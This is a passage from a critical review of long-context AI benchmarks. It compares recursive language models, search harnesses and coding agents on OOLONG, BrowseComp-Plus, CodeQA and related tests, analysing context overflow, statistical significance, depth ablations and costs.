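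CodeQA, part of LongBench v2, has multiple-choice questions about code repositories. The researchers drew 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and gave the systems 1,000 documents for each, always including the ones with the evidence. OOLONG has 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs has 20. The researchers scored OOLONG-Pairs by F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the system listed. An asterisk marks scores from runs that sometimes hit the model's input limit.

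| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text length in tokens | 23,000–4.2M | 6M–11M | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5, full input | 24.0* | 0.0* | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, RLM | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 in OpenCode, full input | 18.0* | 0.0* | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 in OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, full input | 20.0* | 0.0* | 36.0 | 0.1 |
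| Qwen3-Coder, RLM | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder in OpenCode, full input | 12.0* | 0.0* | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder in OpenCode, text in a file | 40.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
| Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, full input | 12.0* | 0.0* | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, text in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent given the text in a file, did about as well as the RLM on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus when both used GPT-5. With Qwen3-Coder, OpenCode beat the RLM by 13 points on BrowseComp-Plus, but the RLM led by 16 points on CodeQA and 24 on OOLONG. OOLONG-Pairs is the only benchmark where the RLM was far ahead with both models.

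This matters for the paper's main claim, that RLMs with GPT-5 outperform Claude Code by a median of 13 per cent. We get that figure from the table if we use Claude Code's scores with the text in a file. The RLM's relative gains on the four benchmarks are then 0, 9, 17 and about 790 per cent, so the median is halfway between 9 and 17. The two systems also used different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the RLM design.

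### A search harness on seven benchmarks

Belcak and colleagues compared full input with their harness, mini-agent. In addition to AA-LCR, RULER and the needle test, they used four benchmarks:

- LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on documents, dialogues, code and tables.
- LOONG has 1,600 questions, in English or Chinese, that typically depend on several complete financial reports, legal cases or academic papers.
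- Counting-Stars scatters 32 marked numbers through a text and asks for all of them. In one variant, some numbers are wrong at first and the text corrects them later.
- BABILong hides short facts in the text of books and asks questions that require combining or counting them.

The table gives scores in per cent. The search results come from runs with a context limit of 16,000 tokens, except for the needle test, where the limit was 48,000.

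| Benchmark | Text length in tokens | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, search | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input | GPT 5.6 Sol, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | about 11,000–2.7M | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG, average score | about 170,000 on average | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | about 100,000 on average | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle test | 16,000–500,000 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
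| RULER, recall | 256,000 and 500,000 | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars, average score | 4,000–128,000 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| BABILong | 64,000–1M | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The score changes range from a loss of 0.4 points on LongBench v2 to a gain of 40 on the needle test, both for Opus 4.5. On RULER, both models gained more than 30 points. Average scores on Counting-Stars look almost unchanged because they give credit for each number found, but the share of questions on which Opus 4.5 found every number rose from 65.1 to 81.2 per cent, and GPT 5.6 Sol's rose from 76.6 to 81.2.

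### When the text does not fit in the window

GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus when given the full input because the documents did not fit in its context window. Any system that can open the files will do better, so the 91-point gain does not measure an improvement in reading.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 20 of the questions with smaller collections of documents. Plain GPT-5 got worse as the number of documents grew, and only systems that worked in several steps still performed reasonably at 100 documents or more. The documents average roughly 6,000 to 11,000 tokens, so only about 25 to 45 of them fit in GPT-5's 272,000-token window. A collection of 100 would usually have exceeded the window, so context rot alone can't explain the decline.

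Overflow probably accounts for much of the gain on CodeQA too. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Claude Code scored only 12.0 with full input, which suggests that many of its runs ended without an answer. One repository in the recorded runs has 900,000 tokens, more than three times GPT-5's window.

The compaction agent is a fairer comparison on CodeQA because it could process the repositories in portions. With GPT-5, it scored 58.0 and the RLM scored 62.0. The paper doesn't give the number of CodeQA questions, but every score is an even number, which fits a set of 50 questions. If that is right, the RLM answered two more questions correctly.

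Belcak and colleagues write that their baseline "receives the entirety of the input". That cannot be true for Opus 4.5 on RULER, because every text has at least 256,000 tokens and the model's context window holds 200,000. Opus 4.5 still recovered 62.5 per cent of the answers, so it must have received at least part of the text. The paper does not explain what happened to the rest.

The token counts for BABILong offer a clue. Its 550 questions cover five text lengths from 64,000 to 1 million tokens. If each length is about double the previous one and has 110 questions, the full texts add up to about 216 million tokens. The recorded input was only 72.1 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 69.4 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. Here is what different ways of handling long texts would produce:

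| Treatment of long texts | Expected input, in millions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Every text goes in whole | 216 |
| The harness cuts every text to 200,000 tokens | 87 |
| The harness cuts every text to 150,000 tokens | 71 |
| The service rejects texts over 200,000 tokens and records no input for them | 21 |

The totals for both models best fit a cut at around 150,000 tokens, which suggests the texts were shortened to that length, though an uneven mix of lengths could give similar totals. If so, the harness also shortened the texts for GPT 5.6 Sol, whose 1.05-million-token window could have held nearly all of them whole.

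The RULER scores are compatible with this explanation. Cutting the texts to between 150,000 and 200,000 tokens would leave 44 to 59 per cent of each text on average. Recall with full input was 62.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 65.5 per cent for GPT 5.6 Sol. Recall could slightly exceed the share of text that remained because a model can still answer some RULER tasks, such as naming the most common words, from part of a text.

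Scores for each text length would help show whether overflow caused the gap. If it did, scores with the full input should nearly match those with search up to the cut-off, then fall sharply. Until such a breakdown or the code is available, the gains on RULER, BABILong and the longest needle texts are best attributed to both overflow and poorer reading, in unknown proportions.

On LongBench v2, by contrast, the difference may be small because the baseline was also searching. If the baseline had received the full input in a single call, nearly all of its input tokens should have been new. The Opus 4.5 baseline instead used 17.6 million new tokens and 263.4 million cached tokens, which the service had already processed in an earlier call. That pattern is typical of an agent that works in many steps and resends its growing history at each one.

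The amount of new text was also small, at about 35,000 tokens per question for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, although the documents run up to 2.7 million tokens. So the comparison on LongBench v2 was probably between a searching agent with compaction and one without. If so, the result provides little evidence about offloading.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

Counting-Stars, AA-LCR, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs are better tests because their texts generally fit in Opus 4.5's context window. LOONG probably belongs with them, though some of its document sets may be too long. The main concern with these benchmarks is whether there were enough questions.

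If a system answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 50 per cent on 50 questions has a standard error of √(0.25/50) = 0.071, or about 7 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 36 to 64 per cent. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two such scores it is about 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only if they differ by about 20 points or more.

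This table applies the calculation to most of the comparisons on texts that fit. For LOONG and Counting-Stars it uses the share of fully correct answers, because the formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong.

| Benchmark | System with offloaded text | Questions | Change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | GPT-5, RLM | 50 | +12.0 | 9.9 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5, OpenCode | 50 | +20.0 | 9.7 |
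| OOLONG | Opus 4.1, Claude Code | 50 | +7.8 | 9.9 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, RLM | 50 | +12.0 | 9.8 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OpenCode | 50 | −12.0 | 9.1 |
| AA-LCR | Opus 4.5, mini-agent | 100 | +19.0 | 6.0 |
| AA-LCR | GPT 5.6 Sol, mini-agent | 100 | +1.0 | 5.4 |
| Counting-Stars | Opus 4.5, mini-agent | 192 | +16.1 | 4.4 |
| Counting-Stars | GPT 5.6 Sol, mini-agent | 192 | +4.6 | 4.2 |
| LOONG | Opus 4.5, mini-agent | 1,600 | +14.5 | 1.7 |
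| LOONG | GPT 5.6 Sol, mini-agent | 1,600 | +7.5 | 1.8 |

All three of Opus 4.5's gains are more than three times their standard errors. For GPT 5.6 Sol, only the LOONG gain is clearly larger than chance. On OOLONG, one of the five changes is barely more than two standard errors, and another is a loss.

These standard errors are somewhat conservative because both systems answered the same questions. If the RLM solved all 22 OOLONG tasks that GPT-5 solved and six more, a gain that consistent would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. If it instead gained ten tasks and lost four, the net change would be the same, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 18 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that RLMs generally solve the same tasks as the baselines plus some others, which is closer to the first case.

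They also ran GPT-5 and the RLM on OOLONG, OOLONG-Pairs and a needle task at lengths from about 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The RLM did consistently better above about 16,000 tokens. Texts of up to about 262,000 tokens in that series fit in GPT-5's window, so overflowing the window can't fully explain the RLM's advantage. Together, these results make a real gain for GPT-5 on OOLONG likely, but 50 tasks are too few to determine its size.

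The RLM's gain on OOLONG-Pairs is much too large to be chance, even with 20 tasks. It scored 58.0, while GPT-5 with full input scored 0.1, and the standard error of the RLM's score would be about 11 points even if the F1 scores were spread as widely as possible. Differences between offloaded systems are less uniform. OpenCode's 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus beats the RLM's 91.3 by four questions out of 150, which is within chance, but OpenCode's 13-point lead with Qwen3-Coder is more than twice the standard error of 5.7 points.

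### Why scores change when the text fits

One plausible reason for the gains is that the model answers from a shorter input. Du, Tian and Ronanki (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that accuracy fell with length even when models could retrieve all the relevant evidence. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence was placed immediately before the question. GPT-4o's results on RULER improved by up to 4 per cent when it was made to recite the evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. A search harness also shortens the input, because only the retrieved passages enter the context window.

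Another possible reason is that the searching agents wrote much more before they answered. On LOONG, Opus 4.5 produced about 190 tokens per question with full input and about 4,200 with search. GPT 5.6 Sol produced roughly 60 with full input and 8,600 with search. On AA-LCR, both models produced fewer than 500 tokens per question with full input and about 3,000 with search. Much of the extra output would have been search commands, but an agent that works in steps can also compare evidence and check its answer. Belcak and colleagues did not ask the models to do a similar amount of work with full input, so their results can't separate the effect of a shorter input from the effect of more reasoning.

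Counting-Stars is less open to this objection. The models found the complete set of numbers more often with search, even though they produced only about 500 tokens per question, compared with about 1,600 with full input. The task is artificial, and its marked numbers suit a search program.

On OOLONG-Pairs, access to code helped a great deal even when the text was not offloaded. Zhang and colleagues tested CodeAct, an agent that can run code but has the full text in its window. With GPT-5, it scored 28.4 when it could also make sub-calls and 24.7 when it had a keyword search tool instead, while the plain model scored 0.1. The answers are also extremely long lists, which a plain model has to write out pair by pair. The coding agents had both code and a file but scored below 7, so those two things are not enough to explain the RLM's 58.0.

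Offloading can also make results worse. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction of the RLM experiments, used DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Test | Full input | RLM, depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Single needle | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Single needle | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Kimi K2 | OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 |

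The reproduction attributes the needle results to the REPL leading the models to over-engineer a simple string-matching problem. The drops may amount to only a few questions, since all the needle scores are multiples of five, as they would be with a set of 20 questions. Kimi K2's loss of 26.6 points on OOLONG is harder to dismiss. Its score with the full input was also far above GPT-5's 44.0, so it had less to gain from a system that divides up the text.

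DeepSeek's score of exactly zero on OOLONG is suspicious, because some questions have only three possible answers (one category is more common than another, less common or equally common), and a model that guessed would get some of those right. The zero looks more like a failure to return answers, perhaps because the text didn't fit in the context window, so the 42-point gain from offloading may also be due to overflow.

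### Costs

Search usually costs less than full input because the model takes in less new text. Belcak and colleagues report the cost in two ways. One is the nominal cost, which is the number of tokens used times the providers' published prices. The table below gives the nominal cost of each whole benchmark in dollars, for the same runs as the scores above.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, search | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input | GPT 5.6 Sol, search |
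|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 274.70 | 185.20 | 79.20 | 90.20 |
| LOONG | 1,367.50 | 502.10 | 1,090.00 | 422.80 |
| AA-LCR | 52.00 | 26.50 | 37.60 | 11.60 |
| Needle test | 74.00 | 4.00 | 56.00 | 0.80 |
| RULER | 880.00 | 102.85 | 725.60 | 45.08 |
| Counting-Stars | 55.00 | 10.60 | 44.00 | 5.40 |
| BABILong | 360.50 | 57.20 | 283.60 | 16.12 |

The doubts about the scores also apply to the full-input figures. If the harness cut the long texts, the figures are lower than they would be for complete texts. The LOONG figures may be estimates, since both models have the same count of 272.0 million input tokens, and different models usually split text into tokens differently.

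The second measure, "estimated optimized retail cost", is a projection of what the runs might cost if providers charged less for short contexts. It starts from the observation that a server generates tokens faster when contexts are short. On three open models, generating a token with a 16,000-token window cost between 14 and 28 per cent of what it cost with a 256,000-token window. Belcak and colleagues rounded the average to 20 per cent and applied it to Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Their estimated price for a context limit of *W* tokens is

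*C*(*W*) = *C*(*W*max) × [0.2 + 0.8 × (*W* − 16,000) / (*W*max − 16,000)]

where *C*(*W*max) is the published price and *W*max is 200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 272,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, the second term is zero and the price falls to one-fifth. They scale input prices down by the same factor.

The paper's charts of savings use this projection. The largest saving is for GPT 5.6 Sol on the needle test, where the cost falls by a factor of 233, from $56.00 to an estimated $0.24. At published prices, the search runs cost $0.80, which reduces the saving to a factor of 70. On LongBench v2, the projection shows GPT 5.6 Sol's cost falling by a factor of 4.4, but at published prices it rose by 14 per cent. The projection may be a fair guide to the cost of running a model on one's own hardware, but customers pay the published prices.

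Zhang and colleagues calculated costs from the providers' API prices. This table gives the average cost per question in dollars, plus or minus one standard deviation across runs. No cost is available for the full-input runs on BrowseComp-Plus.

| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full input | 0.13 ± 0.07 | – | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| GPT-5, RLM | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 1.22 | 0.43 ± 0.85 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
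| Qwen3-Coder, full input | 0.13 ± 0.08 | – | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM | 0.92 ± 1.23 | 0.84 ± 0.63 | 0.61 ± 0.49 | 1.02 ± 0.52 |
| Claude Code, full input | 2.03 ± 0.57 | – | 3.43 ± 1.60 | 6.75 ± 3.57 |
| Claude Code, text in a file | 1.25 ± 0.54 | 2.03 ± 1.49 | 0.98 ± 0.55 | 2.99 ± 1.16 |

Moving the text to a file cut Claude Code's costs on all three benchmarks where a comparison is possible. With GPT-5, the RLM cost slightly less than full input on CodeQA but three times as much on OOLONG. With Qwen3-Coder, it cost 7 to 20 times as much as full input. The paper describes RLM costs as comparable to those of other methods, which is reasonable for GPT-5 but not for Qwen3-Coder against full input. The paper gives no costs for OpenCode, so readers can't tell whether OpenCode, which scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, was cheaper to run there than the RLM, which scored 91.3.

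The RLM's cost also varies widely between runs. On OOLONG with GPT-5, the standard deviation is twice the average, which means that most runs were cheap and a few were very expensive. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median RLM run cost less than the median run of the plain model, and the expensive runs were those in which the RLM struggled to find an answer. A user could set a spending cap, but would lose any right answers that the longer runs would have reached.

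The average BrowseComp-Plus run also cost too little for the models to have read the whole collection. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini, which answers the sub-calls, would cost $1.50 to $2.75 to read 6 to 11 million tokens, or 25 cents per million. The RLM's runs cost $0.99 on average, which would cover about 4 million tokens even if none of it were spent on the root model or on writing answers. The average run must therefore have left at least a third of its collection unread.

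## Does the gain come from recursion or from search?

An RLM differs from a plain model in three ways. The text sits outside the context window, the root model can search and divide it with code, and the code can make sub-calls that read the pieces. Researchers can test what each part contributes with an ablation, which means removing that part and running the same questions again. The results suggest that code and offloaded text are enough when a few passages hold the answer, and that sub-calls help when a model has to interpret every line. The second finding is less secure because the size of the benefit of sub-calls varies greatly between experiments.

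### Scores at depths 0 to 3

Zhang and colleagues ran the RLM with recursion limits from 0 (code only) to 3. A limit of 2 or more allows complete inner RLMs. The root model may use fewer levels than the limit allows. Scores are percentages.

| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
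| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 hardly needed sub-calls. Adding them raised its score from 88.0 to 91.3, or five more right answers out of 150, a difference that could be due to chance. The average cost per question more than doubled, from $0.44 to $0.99. Each answer depends on only a few of the 1,000 documents, so once a search has found the right passages, the root model can read them itself.

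OOLONG is different because the system has to categorize every question in the text. No character pattern reliably picks out all the questions whose answer is a location. Without sub-calls, the root model has to read the lines itself or rely on keywords. GPT-5 scored 36.0 at depth 0 and 56.0 at depth 1, a difference of about two standard errors. The depth-0 score was also below the 44.0 that plain GPT-5 scored with the full input, though that gap could be due to chance.

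Part of the OOLONG difference may come from the instructions, because only the depth-0 prompt demonstrates a keyword search. The ablation therefore changed the instructions as well as removing the sub-calls.

With Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 scored 66.0 on CodeQA and depth 1 scored 56.0, and depth 0 cost about a fifth as much. This fits the idea that search is enough for many questions about code, where file and function names give the model good search terms. But the gap is only about one standard error.

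### Offloaded text and code work together

The effect of offloading the text is harder to separate from the effect of having code. A comparison with CodeAct, which has code but keeps the text in its window, does not cleanly separate them. According to CodeAct's instructions, code runs in a fresh environment and must contain any data it needs, so the model would have to write the text out again before searching it with code. Moving the text into a variable removes that obstacle, so the model gains offloaded text and a practical way to search it at the same time.

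The most useful comparison is on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where the texts fit in GPT-5's window.

| GPT-5 set-up | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text in window, no code | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in window, code and sub-calls | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Text in variable, code only | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text in variable, code and sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |

On OOLONG, only the RLM with sub-calls (depth 1) beat the plain model. On OOLONG-Pairs, the RLM without sub-calls (depth 0) also did well. The texts in OOLONG-Pairs have only 32,000 tokens, so the root model could have printed the lines in parts and categorized them itself. That would also explain why depth 0 cost more per question than depth 1 ($0.69 against $0.33), since GPT-5 would have done the reading instead of the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

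With the text in a file, OpenCode scored 52.0 on OOLONG, only the equivalent of two tasks below the RLM's 56.0. This is a reason for caution about crediting the gain to recursion. An agent with a large window may be able to read a 131,000-token file directly, so sub-calls may not be the only way to cover every line of the text.

### A second set of ablations

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, 2026) repeats the comparison between depths 0 and 1 with the same two models. It reports that the CodeQA set has 50 questions. The table shows how many points each team's RLM gained or lost when it could make sub-calls.

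| Benchmark | Model | Original runs | Apple's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | GPT-5 | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-Coder | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | +4.5 | +6.6 |

Every result on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus changed sign between the two teams. This suggests that plain sub-calls make little consistent difference there, and that Qwen3-Coder's 10-point loss on CodeQA was probably noise. On OOLONG, both teams found a gain with both models, but GPT-5's gain shrank from 20.0 points to 2.5.

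Apple's figures may be more stable because they probably average several runs. Its CodeQA scores include 59.5 and 65.2, but a single run on 50 right-or-wrong questions can only produce multiples of 2%. Apple also used GPT-5-mini to judge answers, which could shift some scores. Sub-calls probably help on OOLONG, but it is still unclear how much.

### Choosing among eight programs

Alizadeh and colleagues argue that recursion matters less than which program the model happens to write. Their system, SRLM (Self-Reflective Program Search for Long Context), makes several attempts and chooses between them. It needs no outside judge to make the choice, and it can run with or without sub-calls. It works as follows:

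1. The model produces eight programs independently for the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. SRLM keeps only the programs that gave the most common answer. This signal is called self-consistency.
3. At each step of a program, the model states its confidence from just above 0 to 100. SRLM divides each figure by 100, takes its logarithm and adds up the results.
4. SRLM multiplies that sum by the number of tokens the model wrote, which includes its reasoning. The program with the product closest to zero wins.

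Suppose two programs both answer 1934 to the question about the Tarrow Point lamp. The first takes three steps with confidences of 90, 95 and 90 and uses 2,000 tokens. The logarithms of those confidences, written as fractions, add up to −0.26, and multiplying by the token count gives a score of about −520. The second takes five steps with confidences of 80 each and uses 6,000 tokens, for a score of about −6,700. SRLM picks the first because it has the higher score, which treats both low confidence and long deliberation as signs of uncertainty.

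In this example, the choice makes no difference because both programs gave the same answer. Under the formulas as written, confidence and length can affect the result only when two or more answers tie for first place. Yet Alizadeh and colleagues found that the full method beat versions that used a single signal, so either ties are common or their implementation differs from the formulas.

These are the scores in per cent. The RLM rows come from Apple's own runs.

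| Model and method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, RLM | 59.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5, RLM without sub-calls | 65.2 | 89.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5, SRLM | 68.9 | 92.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, SRLM without sub-calls | 74.1 | 94.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM | 59.8 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM without sub-calls | 53.8 | 36.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, SRLM | 64.9 | 59.7 | 51.8 |
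| Qwen3-Coder, SRLM without sub-calls | 59.0 | 50.1 | 45.9 |

With GPT-5, SRLM without sub-calls beat the ordinary RLM by 8 to 15 points. With Qwen3-Coder, it scored 13 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and about the same on the other two benchmarks. These results are the main support for the claim that recursion is not the "primary driver" of an RLM's performance.

But SRLM gets eight attempts in this comparison, and the other system gets one. The programs run in parallel, so SRLM takes little extra time, though it still has to run all eight. The result shows that repeated attempts can substitute for sub-calls, but not what sub-calls add when both systems have the same budget.

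The paper's other argument is that most of the gain comes before recursion is added. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder scored 20.0 with full input, 53.8 with code and offloaded text, and 59.8 with sub-calls as well, but much of the first increase probably came from avoiding context overflow. On OOLONG, the same three setups scored 36.0, 39.1 and 45.7, so sub-calls contributed the larger share of the gain.

### When reading in pieces helps

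Apple's tests on all of LongBench v2 complicate the rule that sub-calls help with interpretation. The RLM did relatively well on code and structured data, and less well on documents and dialogue histories, which Alizadeh and colleagues consider more semantically demanding. On texts below 131,000 tokens, the RLM often did worse than the plain model.

This may be compatible with the OOLONG results because a model can interpret each OOLONG question on its own. A sub-call can classify a question as being about a location without seeing the other 3,181 questions, and code can then count the results. A question about whether the harbour board gradually came to trust its harbour master is harder to divide, because a remark from 1950 may look neutral until a reader has seen how the board wrote about him in 1940. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

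Another experiment supports using sub-calls on tasks that divide well. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) replaces plain sub-calls with complete coding agents. The parent agent writes a script that starts many agents in parallel, each with its own context window and tools. On 199 OOLONG tasks with texts from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, the systems built on GPT-5 scored as follows.

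| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Full input | 59.22% |
| RLM | 64.38% |
| Codex, one agent | 71.75% |
| Parent agent with sub-agents | 81.36% |

The single Codex agent extracted answers with regex searches, so the 9.6-point gain over it is some evidence that sending individual entries to a model helps. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because each sub-agent also gets file tools, a planning step and web search. The first three scores come from an earlier paper by Cao and colleagues. Lumer and colleagues treat those scores as exact when they estimate the gain at 4.2 to 14.8 points. Allowing for chance variation in the Codex score as well would widen that range to roughly 1 to 18 points.

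The paper's claim that the gains are consistent at every length doesn't hold up. The sub-agent system scored 66.7 per cent at 4 million tokens, below Codex's average over all lengths, and the paper reports no separate Codex score at that length. It also describes the RLM as unable to run code, which contradicts how an RLM works, so the sub-agent system's 17-point lead over the RLM is hard to interpret.

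### Deeper recursion

GPT-5's scores on OOLONG-Pairs rose with each increase in depth, from 43.9 at depth 0 to 76.0 at depth 3. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, so any single increase could be chance. The total rise of 32 points would be more than two standard errors even if the task scores were as spread out as possible. The average cost rose only from $0.33 at depth 1 to $0.39 at depth 3. On the other three benchmarks, going beyond depth 1 made little difference to GPT-5's scores.

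Daren Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* found no such benefit with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, with OOLONG texts of at most 65,536 tokens.

| Model | Test | Full input | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Single needle | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Single needle | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
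| Kimi K2 | OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

According to Wang's debugging notes, DeepSeek scored zero with full input because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, even though it had found the answers. The 42-point rise at depth 1 is therefore little evidence of better reading. Overflow is also an unlikely explanation because the texts are so short.

The accuracy figures are too weak to support Wang's conclusion that a depth of 2 "breaks current models". On OOLONG, the losses from depth 1 to depth 2 amount to less than two questions for DeepSeek and one for Kimi. On the needle test, DeepSeek fell from 20 right answers with full input to 14 at depth 2. That drop is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time.

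The needle questions may have been faulty. In one failure, DeepSeek was asked for the "special magic numbers for unknown" in the text and replied with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126). The word "unknown" looks like a placeholder that the test script failed to replace with the item's name, although Wang argues that deep recursion made the model stop relying on the text. A model with the whole text in its context window could still find the only magic number there, whereas a search for "unknown" would probably miss it.

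The increase in run time is much clearer. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds per needle question with full input, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Token use fell from about 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, so the extra time can't be due to more reading. Wang points to runs that crashed early and to chains of sub-calls that ran one at a time, rechecking finished work. In one OOLONG run at depth 2, DeepSeek spent 741.5 seconds producing 11,715 tokens.

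Wang's results and the GPT-5 results don't necessarily conflict. An inner RLM has hundreds of entries to sort and check on OOLONG-Pairs, but nothing useful to do on a needle question. The results also come from different models, and some of the failures Wang reports were formatting errors. After 20 minutes on one question, Kimi had counted five abbreviations but returned the line of code that would print the answer instead of the answer.

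### Do syntax errors explain Qwen3-Coder's losses?

Qwen3-Coder scores lower on average at greater recursion depths. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors, since each inner RLM has to write its own code.

Qwen3-Coder's mean score across the four benchmarks fell only from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.5 at depth 3, but its scores on two of them changed much more, in opposite directions. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 to 32.0, while its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 to 68.7, or from 67 right answers to 103. That rise is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If syntax errors alone explained the declines, the BrowseComp-Plus score should have fallen too.

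Errors could still do more damage on OOLONG. If one inner RLM in ten fails, then when a count depends on ten pieces, all ten inner RLMs will succeed only 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35 per cent. A search question whose answer is in one piece needs only that piece's inner RLM to succeed, which happens 90 per cent of the time. This could explain why scores fell on OOLONG and not on BrowseComp-Plus, but it can't explain why they rose on BrowseComp-Plus. They probably rose because an inner RLM can search its own piece again with new terms, which a plain sub-call cannot do.

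Zhang and colleagues also counted errors only at depth 1. Nobody has shown that errors multiplied at depths 2 and 3, so the explanation is plausible for OOLONG but untested.

Stronger evidence that model-written code causes failures comes from a system that removes it. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, kept the offloaded text and the sub-calls but replaced the root model's code with a small set of tested operations, such as split, filter and combine. A planner fixes the number of pieces and model calls in advance. If it splits a text of *n* tokens into *k* parts at a time until each part has at most *t* tokens, the number of rounds is

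⌈log*ₖ*(*n*/*t*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the 500,000-token harbour minutes, with eight parts per split and a limit of 10,000 tokens, this gives two rounds and 64 pieces of about 7,800 tokens each. The process always stops, and it can't produce a syntax error.

This system, λ-RLM, beat the ordinary RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four kinds of task. Average accuracy rose by up to 21.9 points among the weaker models, and the system ran 3.3 to 4.1 times faster. The pattern fits the idea that models that are weak at coding make poor root models. It doesn't show that syntax errors are the main problem, because the planner also prevents bad ways of dividing the text and runaway sub-calls.

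An error can trigger runaway sub-calls. In one correct OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder wrote code to categorize questions in batches of 30. If a batch failed, the code sent each of its questions separately. That step made 382 sub-calls, and Zhang and colleagues judge that the model could have solved the task with far fewer.

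## Which shortcuts appear in recorded runs?

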